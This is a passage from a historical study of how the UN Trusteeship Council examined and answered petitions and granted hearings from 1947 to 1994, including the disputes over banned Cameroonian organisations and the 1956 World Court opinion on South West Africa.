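France and Britain then stopped answering. In a letter of 17 December 1957, Britain told the Council that it would not recognise petitions about the British Cameroons from UPC members, branches or affiliates if they were dated after 30 May 1957, and would send no observations on them. France said it could not consider a document from an organisation prohibited by law, or from a person claiming to belong to one. The table shows the number of petitions left unexamined as a result, and the number later left unexamined for other reasons. The figures come from two volumes of the United Nations study.

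| Session | Territory | Unexamined | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1958 | British Cameroons | 40 | Britain refused to answer |
| Early 1958 | Both Cameroons jointly | 21 | Britain and France refused to answer |
| Early 1958 | French Cameroons | 21 | France refused to answer |
| Mid-1959 | French Cameroons | 59 | France refused to answer |
| Early 1960 | Eight territories | 295 | No special representatives attended |
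| Mid-1960 | Ruanda-Urundi and British Cameroons | 5 | Observations had not arrived |

At the 1958 session the Standing Committee also only partly examined 28 petitions about both Cameroons, because Britain had commented on them and France had not. Another paragraph of the United Nations study gives the number as 8. The refusals did not affect every petition from the party. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Petitions from the Committee of the Union des populations du Cameroun* (1958), a resolution of 14 March, deals in part with a petition from the party's committee in the town of Djoum.

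In 1958 the Council reported the facts to the General Assembly without saying whether the two governments were entitled to refuse. In August 1959 the Soviet Union proposed that the Standing Committee examine the 59 petitions from the French Cameroons after all. India supported the proposal, but the Council rejected it by 9 votes to 4. Seven of the Council's fourteen members administered trust territories at the time, so at least two of the nine votes against came from states that did not.

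At a special session in November 1958, the Council also turned down three requests for hearings on the French Cameroons, one by 7 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions and the other two by 7 to 6 with 1 abstention. According to the United Nations study, opponents argued that the Fourth Committee had already heard these petitioners at length and could hear them again, and that the matter under discussion was for Council members alone. None of the objections recorded in the study concerned the ban.

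### Were the governments entitled to refuse?

The governments had a serious case. A state fighting a banned party has reason to avoid anything that looks like recognition, and by 1957 UPC members were in armed revolt. Article 87 of the Charter also provides for examining petitions "in consultation with the administering authority". In August 1959, Australia's representative, Kelly, told the Council that the Soviet proposal departed from this clause. Rule 90(4) gave him some support, because it let the Standing Committee begin work between sessions only on petitions for which it already had the government's observations.

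But France could have answered the UPC's petitions without writing to the party, because a government sent its observations to the UN and the Secretary-General dealt with the petitioner. It could have stated that it did not recognise the party and still told the Council whether, for example, the police had arrested a particular man. France had itself suggested in 1956 that the UN write to the people behind the petitions, so it evidently thought then that these people could be separated from the party.

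The ban under domestic law did not determine who could petition the UN. The Council accepted petitions from anyone, including foreigners and anonymous petitioners, and its rules did not require a petitioner's organisation to be legal in the territory. A member of a dissolved party was still an inhabitant of a trust territory. If the administering authority's refusal was valid, a government could deprive its strongest critics of a full examination of their petitions by outlawing their organisation.

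Article 87 does not fully support Kelly's argument, because the Charter requires consultation, not consent, and France and Britain had a fair opportunity to comment. If their silence could stop an examination, they would have a veto. Earlier in the same meeting, on another subject, Kelly himself had pointed out that the trusteeship agreement for New Guinea committed Australia to cooperate with all the Council's functions under Article 87.

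The better reading is that the Council could not compel a reply but was free to examine the petitions without one. This would have been harder, and to be fair the Council would have had to treat uncontested claims with caution. Still, it could have compared the petitions with each other and with the reports of visiting missions, and recommended an investigation where they seemed credible. The Soviet representative, Antonov, argued similarly that a missing reply was no reason to deny people an examination of their petitions.

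### Seven hundred petitions in four meetings

A different dispute arose over petitions that France did answer. On 17 July 1959 the Council considered a report from the Standing Committee on 763 petitions from the French Cameroons. According to the UN Trusteeship Council's *1016th Meeting* (1959), the Soviet Union complained that the committee had dealt with all of them in four meetings, about 190 at each. It had discussed the first twenty properly, with questions and answers, and then begun to take petitions in groups, one of about 700. The working paper for these groups listed the petitions' numbers but not their contents.

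Antonov blamed France for the backlog. Some of the petitions dated from 1957, but France had only recently sent its observations. It had not sent a special representative to the committee since the middle of 1958, nor had it agreed to an examination without one. When the special representative came, he repeated the written replies and refused to answer Soviet questions. Antonov also objected to the committee's treatment of the petitions from banned organisations. The French Government's *58 petitions concerning the Cameroons under French Administration* (1959), a three-page paper of 3 July, was titled as observations, so in his view the committee could have discussed those petitions too.

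France's representative, Koscziusko-Morizet, called the Soviet charges slander and propaganda. He said that the General Assembly had thoroughly discussed the situation earlier that year and had judged these same petitions on their merits, with some of the petitioners present. He also said that France had inquired into the complaints and made a special representative available. The committee's chairman, Caston, replied that the committee had followed the rules strictly. It had voted 5 to none that it did not need to vote on certain Soviet proposals, and he had allowed four days for members to draft others. Caston was not a neutral witness, because he represented Britain, which had itself refused to answer UPC petitions.

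India's defence carries more weight because nearly three weeks later India voted with the Soviet Union on the 59 refused petitions. Rasgotra said his delegation had carefully read each of the 700 petitions. He argued that if the committee had examined every one, it would still have been at work after the territory became independent on 1 January 1960. The territory now had its own government, and he expected its prime minister, Ahmadou Ahidjo, to put right any personal grievances. Ahidjo was unlikely to do this for UPC supporters, since his government was fighting the party.

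With his argument about time, Rasgotra came close to conceding the Soviet claim that the committee had not examined the petitions one by one. The procedure the Council had adopted in 1957 did allow petitions to be grouped, with a single document replacing them when an unusually large number concerned the same incident. That document was supposed to set out the facts in the petitioners' own words, with their names and the dates and places of origin. A list of numbers would not have met this standard, although France's delay had left the committee little time to do better.

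The Council approved the committee's three resolutions by 12 votes to 1. The United Arab Republic, which had received the report only that morning, did not take part. It had asked for a postponement of up to forty-eight hours, and the Council had refused by 7 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions.

### Waiting for an official in 1960

At the session in early 1960, the Council had 393 specific petitions on its agenda and adopted resolutions on three. It closed another 95 without further action because the French Cameroons had become independent. It left the remaining 295 pending because no special representatives had come from the territories concerned. According to the United Nations study, 127 of them were from Somaliland and 124 from the British Cameroons. The Soviet Union argued that the Standing Committee should have examined them anyway and should meet between sessions if necessary.

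The delay lasted only a few months for most petitioners. At its next session the committee reported on 359 of the 388 petitions on the agenda and on 111 that the Council added later. But 22 of the delayed petitions were from Togoland under French administration, where trusteeship ended on 27 April 1960. The Council then closed all 24 outstanding specific petitions from that territory without examining them.

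## How the committee and the Council decided

In 1947 the Council decided that only its full membership could judge petitions. From 1952 a committee of six examined petitions and drafted the Council's answers. After 1962, when few petitions were left, the Council did this work itself.

### The debate of 28 March 1947

On the evening of 27 March 1947, as petitions were beginning to arrive, the Council's president, Sayre, suggested that small committees study them while the Council went on writing its rules. Each committee would have three members, including one from the government concerned. It would recommend what to do, and the full Council would decide. According to the record of the next morning's meeting (UN Trusteeship Council, 1947), Sayre called this a "housekeeping arrangement" and hoped it would save time.

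Berendsen of New Zealand supported the committees if they would only work out how the Council should consider petitions, but he objected to letting them judge the substance. He thought it unwise even to consider forming an opinion on a petition, "however minor", before hearing from the administering authority. His own government was the subject of a petition from Western Samoa, which he called by far the most important one before the Council. He stressed that New Zealand welcomed a discussion of it.

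This argument had some force, since people who have heard only one side may find it hard to change their minds. But under Sayre's plan the committee would have included the government concerned and not the petitioner. Liu Chieh of China agreed that the Council should wait for the government's special representative, but added that it might sometimes want to hear the petitioner too. He was willing to let a committee check whether a petition presented a case to answer, but he thought a few more days of discussion in the Council were justified when the welfare of millions was at stake.

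Khalidy of Iraq wanted five members on each committee because he thought three were too few to represent both administering and other states. Makin of Australia opposed delegating the work. He thought the petitioner and the government both had a right to the full Council's attention, and that a smaller body might not convince them it had considered their case properly. Sayre gave way, and the Council postponed the committees until it had settled its rules on petitions.

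The rules of April 1947 came closer to Makin's position than to Berendsen's. Rule 90 barred the committee from any "appraisal of the substance", whether or not the government had replied, although making the committee wait for the reply would have been enough to meet Berendsen's objection. The rule called for an ad hoc committee, which the Council could appoint anew at each session that dealt with petitions. Half its members had to come from administering states.

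### From ad hoc committees to a standing committee

The early committees dealt mainly with preliminaries. In November 1947, one reported on which petitions were admissible and how to classify them. The Council's record of the discussion includes a petition that was admissible because it concerned a trust territory, but that only the Council could decide on. In early 1949, the Council set up a committee of Belgium, Mexico, the Soviet Union and the United States "to screen petitions" (UN Trusteeship Council, 1949).

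This arrangement left the Council to judge every specific complaint in full session. In 1950 the General Assembly recommended a standing committee in resolution 435 (V). The Council created one on 13 March 1952 by resolution 425 (X), *Procedure for the examination of petitions*.

The new Standing Committee on Petitions worked fast. Its first report was on the Council's agenda on 26 March 1952 and its seventy-fifth on 3 June 1954, according to Trusteeship Council records. By mid-June 1953 the committee had held about seventy meetings. Its members that summer, according to a United Nations index, were three administering powers (Belgium, New Zealand and the United States) and three non-administering members (the Dominican Republic, El Salvador and the Soviet Union).

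Rule 90 of the Trusteeship Council's 1956 rules required the committee to report on each petition in the established procedure and gave it a power that the 1947 rules had withheld, to recommend what the Council should do. The committee could question the administering authority or the special representative and tell the Secretariat to carry out studies. The rule gave it no power to summon witnesses or visit the territory, so it depended heavily on the papers and on the official who came to explain them.

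The Council appointed the committee's members at the end of each regular session, and they served until the end of the next one. The committee therefore existed all year round, and under rule 90 it was to meet "as often as necessary". According to the United Nations study of the Council's practice, the Council disposed of 2,624 specific petitions between 1947 and the end of its 18th session in August 1956, including 956 in the last four regular sessions of that period.

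### Votes and the chair

Under rule 67 of the 1956 rules, the committee voted by the same procedure as the Council, including its rule on ties. With all six members present, therefore, neither the administering nor the non-administering members could pass a draft that the other group unanimously opposed. This applied to drafts that simply accepted an administering authority's account as well as to drafts that criticised it.

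The two groups did not always vote as blocs. In 1956 the committee voted 4 to 2 to adopt Belgium's wording for answers to dissolved organisations in the French Cameroons, so at least one state without territories voted with Belgium.

Governments could help judge petitions about territories they administered, and Rule 90 did not require them to withdraw. In 1960 the committee's administering members were Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to figures in the United Nations study, the Council dealt with 469 specific petitions at its mid-year session. Of these, 158, or about a third, came from territories that these three states governed.

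Rule 52 let the Council's president hand the chair to the vice-president if he thought he should not preside over a particular question, including questions about trust territories. Rule 67 extended this to committee chairmen. When a president stepped aside, his government kept its vote.

The committee's draft then went to the Council, where members could amend it or ask for separate votes on its parts. Any member could also have a statement of minority views attached to a recommendation. Under rule 57, the Secretary-General was to circulate drafts 24 hours ahead "to the extent possible". The Council could postpone a draft circulated later than that but did not have to, so the United Arab Republic could not insist on a postponement in July 1959.

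### What an answer looked like

A resolution's title usually named the petitioner, as in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Emmanuel Q. Attiogbe, Otto Ametepe and Louis Azih* (1955), a resolution of 10 March 1955 on the future of Togoland. The text opened by stating that the Council had examined the petition, as in the draft resolution in the Council's *Petition Concerning Trust Territories in General* (1954). According to the United Nations study, the committee usually began the decision clauses that followed by drawing the petitioner's attention to the observations of the administering authority and its special representative. It then added recommendations "wherever necessary".

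A decision on a land claim from the mid-1950s shows how this worked for an individual. A man wanted legal title to a piece of property, and the committee discussed the drafting and rewrote the first paragraph of its answer. The UN Trusteeship Council record gives the new wording, which has three parts:

- "Draws the attention of the petitioner". The paragraph is addressed to the man who complained and asks nothing of the government.
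- "to the statements of the Administering Authority and its representative". The information comes from the government, and the Council passes it on without saying whether it has checked it.
- "that it is open to him" to apply again for legal title. The paragraph names two ways of doing this, a procedure for determining property rights and registration.

This was more useful than a bare reference to the government's reply, because the man learned what he could do next and had an official statement he could show to a local land office. But he did not learn from the paragraph whether he had a good claim to the land or why he still had no title. The committee adopted the draft by 5 votes to none, with 1 abstention.

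The committee next considered a petition from Maurice Moffi and other representatives of the Ipouabato family in the French Cameroons. The Soviet member, Sumskoi, said one item in the draft answer seemed "almost meaningless" as it stood, and Tarazi of Syria agreed. At this stage, members evidently read the answers to individual families closely enough to argue about single lines.

The draft answer to the UPC branch in M'Balmayo about Abessolo's early imprisonment went further. It expressed regret, which amounted to a judgment on what had happened. This was easy for the Council because France had admitted the mistake. The clause on separating judicial and administrative powers was addressed to the government. It concerned everyone who might come before a judge in the territory, but it came too late to change Abessolo's case.

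Committee members who believed the government and members who doubted it could both vote for the phrase "draws the attention", since it left open who was right. But a petitioner who received only a reference to the observations could not tell whether the Council had rejected his complaint, lacked the evidence to judge it or failed to agree.

The government was also the last to comment on the facts. A petition by the International League for the Rights of Man, a non-governmental organisation, led to a draft that would have let petitioners see and answer a government's observations before the decision. The committee revised this draft, which appears in *Petition Concerning Trust Territories in General*, in June 1954, but the rules of 1956 include no step for petitioners to reply.

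### One answer for many petitions

The Council did not always adopt a separate resolution for each specific petition. In 1956, for example, many of the letters from the French Cameroons were about violent incidents in April and May 1955. The Council had already adopted a resolution on many petitions about the same events, so it reaffirmed that resolution instead of writing a new one.

The Committee on Classification of Communications later used a similar shortcut for letters that were mainly about a general question but also described an incident. According to the United Nations study, the committee checked whether the Council had already applied the established procedure to a petition about that incident. If so, the Secretariat added a footnote citing the earlier document's number. This saved the Council from examining the same event repeatedly, but a letter from someone who had seen something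 new might also receive only a footnote.

The table shows how many specific petitions the Council's resolutions covered in the procedure's last busy years. The figures come from the United Nations study.

| Session | Resolutions | Specific petitions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 3 | 3 |
| Mid-1960 | 80 | 448 |
| Mid-1961 | 28 | 45 |
| January 1962 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-1962 | 1 | 1 |
| 1963 to 1966 | 0 | 0 |

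In mid-1960 each resolution covered between five and six petitions on average. The Council was still handling petitions far more individually than in July 1959, when it approved three resolutions covering 763 petitions.

The closest thing to an answer to a general-problems petition was the Council's yearly report on the territory. After the Council debated conditions there, a small drafting committee (in its later years, split equally between administering and other states) wrote conclusions and recommendations for the Council to adopt and send to the General Assembly. A petitioner who asked for more schools might find a sentence about schools in the report, but nothing linking it to his petition.

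In June 1954 Ryckmans of Belgium, itself an administering state, told the Council that it made too many of those recommendations and that many were routine. According to the UN Trusteeship Council record, he saw no need to repeat every year that a territory should develop its medical and educational services. He wanted the Council to comment only where progress fell short of what the territory could achieve. Fewer and sharper recommendations might well have carried more weight, but they would also have spared administering authorities some criticism.

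### Telling the petitioner and checking afterwards

Under rule 93, which had the same wording in 1947 and 1956, the Secretary-General sent the petitioner the Council's decision and the records of its public meetings on the petition. The records showed the petitioner which governments had spoken for him and what the special representative had said in reply to members' questions.

Language limited the value of the Council's answers to petitioners. People could petition in any language, but under the United Nations rules of 1947 the Council issued its official records in English and French, and its resolutions in those languages and in Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Rule 35 allowed it to publish documents in other languages, but no rule required the Secretary-General to translate an answer for the petitioner. Many petitioners must have needed a teacher, a clerk or a party official to read them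 the result.

Rule 90(6) required the Standing Committee to name the petitions on which the Council, after making a recommendation, did not need "special information" about the action the government had taken. This implies that governments were otherwise expected to report back, and that the Council could waive the requirement case by case. A waiver made sense when, for instance, the government had already put the matter right. But the petitioner, who was usually best placed to know whether anything had changed, had no say in it.

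A resolution that only drew attention to the government's observations contained no recommendation, so there was nothing to follow up. Even when a government did report back, the Secretary-General was not obliged under rule 93 to tell the petitioner what the government had done since, because the rule covered only the Council's own actions.

### "A mere formality"

In mid-1961 India proposed ending the Standing Committee because it expected few petitions at the next session. Tanganyika was to become independent in December, and the General Assembly was itself about to take up the situation in Ruanda-Urundi.

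The Soviet Union supported India with a harsher argument. It said, according to the United Nations study, that examination of petitions by the Standing Committee and the Committee on Classification had become "a mere formality". Often the committees simply drew the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's observations. The Soviet Union added that the Standing Committee was not really a standing committee, because it did not meet between sessions.

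Australia replied that it was too optimistic to expect few enough petitions for the Council to examine them all itself, and that a preliminary examination was still useful. The reply, as the study summarises it, answered India's point about numbers but did not address the Soviet charge about quality.

There is good evidence for the charge in the late 1950s. The Standing Committee reviewed the provisional classification of 13,639 communications between 1957 and 1959 and changed it for three of them. With so many to check, it is more likely that members rarely looked closely than that the original sorting was very accurate. The handling of some 700 petitions as a single group in 1959 also suggests a lack of close review.

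The charge fits the mid-1950s less well. In the land case the committee rewrote its answer to make it clearer, and in Abessolo's case it criticised what officials had done and asked for a reform. These are only a few of thousands of decisions, so they cannot show how often the committee took such care. But they do show that the committee could use its usual opening clause after a real examination of the complaint, and that the clause was empty when members used it without one.

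The Council voted 8 to none, with 5 abstentions, for a proposal by the United Arab Republic to put off the decision and elect no new members to the Standing Committee. At the same meeting, it abolished the Committee on Classification without objection.

### Closing the files

Meanwhile the Council was closing the files of one territory after another. Besides the specific petitions from the French Cameroons and French Togoland, in 1960 it closed 1,948 petitions from the French Cameroons about general problems. It also closed two petitions from Somaliland shortly before the territory became independent.

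In January 1962 the Council met for only two days. It decided not to consider the petitions from Tanganyika and the British Cameroons, where trusteeship had ended, and it sent those from Ruanda-Urundi to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee. It held the remaining three petitions over to the next session.

There was a strong legal reason to close a file when a trusteeship agreement ended. The UN's authority over the territory came from that agreement, and without it there was no administering authority left to advise. If the petition demanded independence, the request was also moot.

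The reason was weaker for a complaint about something the old administration had already done. A man who said that French police had beaten him in 1957 still had a grievance against France after independence, and France, as a member of the United Nations, could have answered it. The Council could at least have finished examining such petitions and recorded its view, even if the new state had to deal with any practical consequences. Instead, because of the delay, a petitioner who had waited two years did not get his case examined.

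### The Council on its own, 1962 to 1994

By the summer of 1962 only Nauru, New Guinea and the Pacific Islands were still under trusteeship, and the Council had ten petitions before it. The United Kingdom proposed deleting rule 90. The Council agreed without objection in resolution 2134 (XXIX), which ended the Standing Committee. From then on the full Council examined each petition, as Makin had wanted in 1947.

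The Council's answers to petitions did not become fuller. Of the ten petitions in 1962, the Council adopted a resolution on one, took other decisions on six and took no action on three. Between 1963 and 1966 it examined twenty more and took various decisions on them, but adopted no resolutions.

According to the United Nations study of the late 1960s, the petitions and other letters from New Guinea raised various complaints. Former soldiers said they faced discrimination over land and loans. Other letters were about land disputes, local officers being paid less than expatriates, and women being paid less than men for work of equal value. One asked for a woman on the next visiting mission, so that women leaders could speak to her freely and apart from men. The Council took note of the letters and the government's observations. It then drew the petitioners' attention to those observations and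 to its own deliberations and decisions, much as the Standing Committee would have done.

Petitioners could also get what they wanted before the Council decided anything. Hammer DeRoburt, the head chief of Nauru, petitioned about his stalled talks with the administering governments over the island's phosphate. When the Council took up his three petitions in 1967, he attended as an adviser to the administering authority's special representative. He told members that the talks had resumed, which had been the main aim of the petitions, and proposed withdrawing the petitions. The Council took no action. It is unclear how much the petitions had contributed to the new talks, and the case would not appear in a count of the Council's resolutions.

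After New Guinea became independent in 1975, the Pacific Islands were the only remaining trust territory. In 1983 the legislature of Ponape, one of the states of Micronesia, asked for a vote on 21 June about the islands' future relationship with the United States to be postponed. The British representative raised the request in the Council and asked the United States to comment. The UN Trusteeship Council record shows that the American representative replied immediately that the Micronesians' own elected governments controlled these votes. Under the old procedure, a specific petition would have gone to a committee with written observations. In this case, a member's question and the American reply replaced these steps, which left less time for anyone to check the reply.

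Palau was the last trust territory. When the Council reviewed the situation there for the year to September 1990, some petitioners warned against ending the trusteeship too early, according to *Council reviews situation in Palau*. The Council could hear such concerns until Palau became independent in 1994.

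## Oral petitions and hearings

People who wrote to the Council normally had no chance to answer what the administering government said about them. A hearing in New York could give them that chance, because members could question them in person. The Council received 55 requests for hearings between 1947 and 1959 and granted 35. Petitioners could also ask to address the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where the administering states had too few votes to block these requests.

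### Getting permission to speak

Rule 80 of the United Nations rules of 1956 let the Council hear petitioners "in support or elaboration" of written petitions they had already submitted, but they had to keep to the subject of those petitions. The Council could hear a purely oral petition only in exceptional cases, and only if it and the administering authority knew the subject beforehand. According to the United Nations study, several members asked for these limits at the first session in 1947, and the Council adopted them unanimously.

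The petitioner sent a request for a hearing to the Secretary-General, either directly or through the administering authority, which had to pass it on promptly. The Secretary-General notified the Council's members, and the Council voted. If the vote was tied, the request failed, as any other proposal would.

Between sessions, the Council's president could grant a hearing on his own, but he first had to ask the administering authority whether there were "substantial reasons" for the Council to discuss the matter. If the authority thought there were, the president had to wait for the Council's decision. Any administering authority could therefore delay a hearing, but it could prevent one only by winning the Council's vote.

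Speaking to a visiting mission was much easier, since the mission came to the territory at the UN's expense. Under rule 89 the mission recorded what people told it, and the Secretary-General circulated the record to the Council's members and sent it to the administering authority for comment. But the opportunity was brief; according to the United Nations study, the 1955 mission spent 16 days in British Togoland and 19 in French Togoland. The local authority also received a copy of each record, so speaking to the mission was no safer than handing it a letter.

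Rule 91 allowed the Council to appoint one or more of its members' representatives to accept oral petitions on its behalf. The Council could also refer an oral petition to the Standing Committee on Petitions, as it did in 1952 after hearing a spokesman for the Meru of Tanganyika. The committee then heard the petitioners as well.

### What a hearing involved

The Council normally met at UN headquarters, so petitioners who wanted to speak had to travel there. Rule 98 required the United Nations to pay the travel expenses of visiting missions, but no rule required it to pay those of petitioners. The rules on petitions also did not require an administering authority to let a petitioner leave the territory, or the United States to let him in. A political movement that could raise money for a fare therefore had a large advantage over a farmer with a complaint about his land.

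Several petitioners did not attend the hearings the Council had granted them. Three organisations sent nobody to hearings granted by 1954, one applicant failed to appear in early 1958, and so did three petitioners from Somaliland in 1960. The United Nations studies do not give a reason, though the cost of the journey is an obvious possibility.

Language was another obstacle. The Council's rules on interpretation covered speeches by governments' representatives, who could speak in Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish and have the Secretariat interpret for them. A representative who preferred another language had to provide his own interpretation into English or French. The rules did not mention petitioners, but one who spoke only Somali or Kinyarwanda would probably have had to bring an interpreter.

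The Council could hold a hearing in private, which might protect a frightened witness from neighbours or the press. But the administering authority that governed him could still read the record, because it was a UN member and rule 49 opened the records of private meetings to all members.

A petitioner could address the Council but had no right to take part in the debate that followed. In mid-1953 the Council refused one petitioner's request to join, without a vote, in the rest of its examination of conditions in his territory, although the government's special representative could take part on those terms. Members could therefore put the petitioner's points to the representative and hear his reply, but the petitioner could respond only if they gave him the floor again.

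Most hearings were about the future or general condition of a territory. The first petitioner to appear was Sylvanus Olympio, who spoke for the Ewe in December 1947. Most of those who came after the Meru spokesman also raised general questions, and all six hearings that the Council granted in 1955 and 1956 dealt with such questions. This reversed the order of priority for written petitions, where specific complaints came first.

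The Council generally did not adopt a separate resolution after hearing a general statement. Members took the statement into account when they discussed the territory, and in 1955 and 1956 the Council timed five of the six hearings to coincide with that discussion. The sixth, for petitioners from the French Cameroons, took place in mid-1956, one session after the discussion, and the Council adopted a resolution with recommendations to France. The late hearing may have helped, since members could not leave the petitioners' points to the general debate.

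### How many people the Council heard

The figures below come from three volumes of the United Nations study.

| Period | Requests | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1954 | 26 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 1955 and 1956 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 43% |
| 1957 to 1959 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 73% |
| Total | 55 | 35 | 20 | 64% |

By August 1956 the Council had granted only 24 hearings, about one for every 109 specific petitions it had disposed of.

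The fall in 1955 and 1956 mostly involved the French Cameroons, where France was suppressing the UPC. Seven of the eight requests that the Council refused in those years came from that territory, as did at least twelve of the twenty it refused over the whole period. Much of the recovery after 1956 came from other territories. According to the United Nations study, between 1957 and 1959 the Council granted three hearings each on Tanganyika and Somaliland, and two each on the Pacific Islands and the French Cameroons.

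Few people asked to speak once most of the territories had left the system. The United Nations study counts seven people who were heard in mid-1960, on the Pacific Islands, Ruanda-Urundi and the British Cameroons. Two more were heard on Tanganyika in 1961, and one on the Pacific Islands in 1963.

### Reasons for saying no

The Council sometimes refused hearings that it thought would do no good. In mid-1953, on the Standing Committee's advice, it turned down four petitioners from Ruanda-Urundi on the grounds that a hearing would not advance their interests. In early 1955 it told three petitioners from the French Cameroons to take their grievances to the next visiting mission, which did not arrive until October. This could be sensible for an individual complaint, since the mission could investigate on the spot. But the petitioners had presumably asked to come to New York because they thought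 a hearing would help them.

The Council refused other requests because of who would be heard. In early 1956 it refused to hear three political organisations from the French Cameroons, by 7 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions, because France had dissolved them. In 1955 it refused, by 7 votes to 4 with 1 abstention, to let an organisation in British Togoland send a lawyer who lived outside the territory. Opponents said that the Fourth Committee had turned down a similar request, and that agreeing would set a precedent that the Council might find hard to control. The decision put people with little experience of international meetings at a disadvantage, because governments could bring any advisers they liked.

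The main argument over petitioners who lived outside the trust territories came in mid-1958, when the Council considered two requests to speak about the Pacific Islands. Britain advised caution about such petitioners. Its representative said that the inhabitants already had such good means of petitioning that the Council might not need to hear anyone else, and that it should be particularly concerned with the inhabitants' own views. Australia wanted the Council to weigh many factors, including the petitioner's nationality, his connection with the territory and the attitude of the administering authority. It also questioned whether it was wise to hear "a stream of petitioners" who lived near UN headquarters. France proposed a simpler test of whether the petitioner was qualified to speak and had something to tell the Council.

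India and the Soviet Union replied that neither rule 77, on who could petition, nor rule 80, on hearings, distinguished between inhabitants and other people. They added that the General Assembly had already heard non-residents, and that the Council could hardly consider itself barred from doing the same. The Council granted the hearing without opposition.

India and the Soviet Union were clearly right about the rules. But the rules provided only that the Council "may" hear petitioners, so members were free to consider how much a particular outsider knew. The French test would have let them do this without excluding anyone in advance. A residence test would have excluded exiles, who were often best able to describe why they had left. Australia's worry about people living near New York had some basis, since the journey was expensive for everyone else.

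Britain raised the question again in early 1959, over a request to speak about Tanganyika. The Council granted the request by 7 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, and asked the Standing Committee to study the principle. Because abstentions did not count, half the Council could grant a hearing if the other half abstained.

The United States asked the Pacific Islands petitioners to speak only about the welfare of the inhabitants, and not about matters that other UN organs were considering. Similarly, in mid-1959 the Council refused, by 7 votes to 2 with 3 abstentions, to grant a hearing on the French Cameroons because the subject was not on its agenda.

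The Council sometimes refused to hear petitioners who had already spoken to the Fourth Committee. In early 1954 it refused a representative of an organisation in the French Cameroons for this reason, by 6 votes to 5 with 1 abstention. Opponents of hearings used the same argument when they defeated the three requests from the French Cameroons in November 1958. They added that the Council had no obligation to grant hearings automatically, and had to balance petitioners' rights against the United Nations' own rules and responsibilities. Refusing these requests saved time, but the argument was sound only if the two bodies would make the same use of what they heard. The Council questioned officials about a territory for several meetings and wrote detailed recommendations, so a petitioner could have good reason to want to address both.

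### The Fourth Committee as a second audience

The Fourth Committee was hearing people from trust territories by 1952 at the latest. The earliest resolutions that Scartozzi cites on the subject date from that year. The Committee's authority came from Article 87 of the Charter. The administering states were a small minority in the Committee and could not win or even tie a vote without many allies.

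France wanted the Committee to take up petitions only after the Council had examined them. In the early 1950s its representative, Pignon, said he favoured hearings in principle, because the Charter had established the right of petition for the inhabitants' benefit, but according to the United Nations record he described the Committee as an "organ of appeal". Another speaker at the same meeting thought that some petitioners should apply to the Council first and could renew their request when the Committee discussed the Council's report.

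Going to the Council first had practical advantages. The Council had the territory's annual report and the special representative before it, so it could check a petitioner's claims more easily than the Committee could. But the Charter does not require petitioners to start in the Council, and doing so was unattractive to those whose opponents had half the votes there. Petitioners could also face objections in both bodies, as France told the Committee that they should have gone to the Council, while opponents in the Council said that they had already spoken to the Committee.

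Some governments tried instead to have requests screened before they reached the full Committee. In 1953 Britain proposed a sub-committee on requests for hearings. According to the UN record, Uruguay's representative, Rodríguez Fabregat, feared it would restrict hearings and doubted it would save work, since the full Committee would have to study each case again. Israel later proposed a sub-committee to decide whether the Committee needed a procedure for petitions. The UN record shows that Yemen's representative, Chamandi, replied that Article 87 could serve its purpose only if the Committee heard the people concerned directly.

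France also raised its objection to banned organisations in the Committee. When a Cameroonian named Ngue Ngue asked to speak for an association, France's representative, Bargues, said he would have accepted a request from him as an individual. According to the United Nations record, Bargues voted against this request because Ngue Ngue was also asking on behalf of other people, including a man in prison and members of organisations that France had dissolved. Bargues's position would have let Ngue Ngue speak for himself but not for others, and his claim to represent others was probably what gave his evidence its political weight.

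A movement that the Trusteeship Council had refused could try again when the General Assembly met in the autumn, and it did not need any administering state's support. Its spokesman would reach every UN member, including newly independent states with no seat on the Council. The Assembly was most useful for large political demands, which it could turn into a resolution of its own. It did little for someone with a claim to a pension or a plot of land, because such cases depended on local facts, and the Council had the detailed procedure for examining them.

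Delegates in each body also used the other's decisions as arguments. Opponents of the Togoland lawyer cited the Committee's refusal of a similar request, while India and the Soviet Union cited the Assembly's acceptance of non-residents. A petitioner who won a hearing in the Committee thus made it easier for similar petitioners to win one in the Council, even if the Council declined to hear him on the ground that he had already said enough.

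### The World Court's opinion of 1956

The Fourth Committee's willingness to hear petitioners led to a legal dispute over South West Africa. In 1950 the International Court of Justice had advised that South Africa was still bound by its obligations under the League mandate and that the General Assembly should supervise it. The Court said this supervision "should not exceed" what had applied under the League and should follow the League's procedure "as far as possible". In 1953 the Assembly set up a Committee on South West Africa to examine reports and petitions on these terms. South Africa sent the committee no reports or petitions, and did not comment on the petitions that reached the committee by other routes.

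The new committee received its first request for a hearing in 1955 and referred it to the Assembly. According to the International Court of Justice case file, Mexico, Pakistan, Syria, Thailand and the United States proposed that the Fourth Committee declare such hearings inadmissible because the League had never allowed them. The United Nations record shows that Canada also argued for staying close to the League's practice. The five countries later withdrew their proposal, and on 3 December 1955 the Assembly voted 32 to 5, with 19 abstentions, to consult the Court. In another resolution that session, the Assembly recorded that it had itself heard the Reverend Michael Scott, who spoke for the territory's African inhabitants, and sent his statements to the committee.

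On 1 June 1956 the International Court of Justice advised, by eight votes to five, that letting the committee grant oral hearings to petitioners would be consistent with the Court's 1950 opinion. This applied only to people who had already sent a written petition, and only if the Assembly was satisfied that hearings were necessary for effective supervision.

The majority's reasoning had three main steps:

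1. **The League could have allowed hearings.** The League's Council had created the right of petition itself, so it had the power to authorise hearings as well. The report that it adopted in 1927 even left room for an "exceptional procedure" if the usual sources of information failed. The General Assembly had inherited the same authority, including the parts that the League never used.
2. **Hearings would not add to South Africa's burden.** Without South Africa's comments, the committee might have to accept a petitioner's claims untested. Questioning him would let it judge them better, which was in South Africa's interest too.
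3. **The earlier opinion allowed for changed circumstances.** The words "as far as possible" left room for adjustments, and South Africa's refusal to cooperate had made the League's procedure unworkable.

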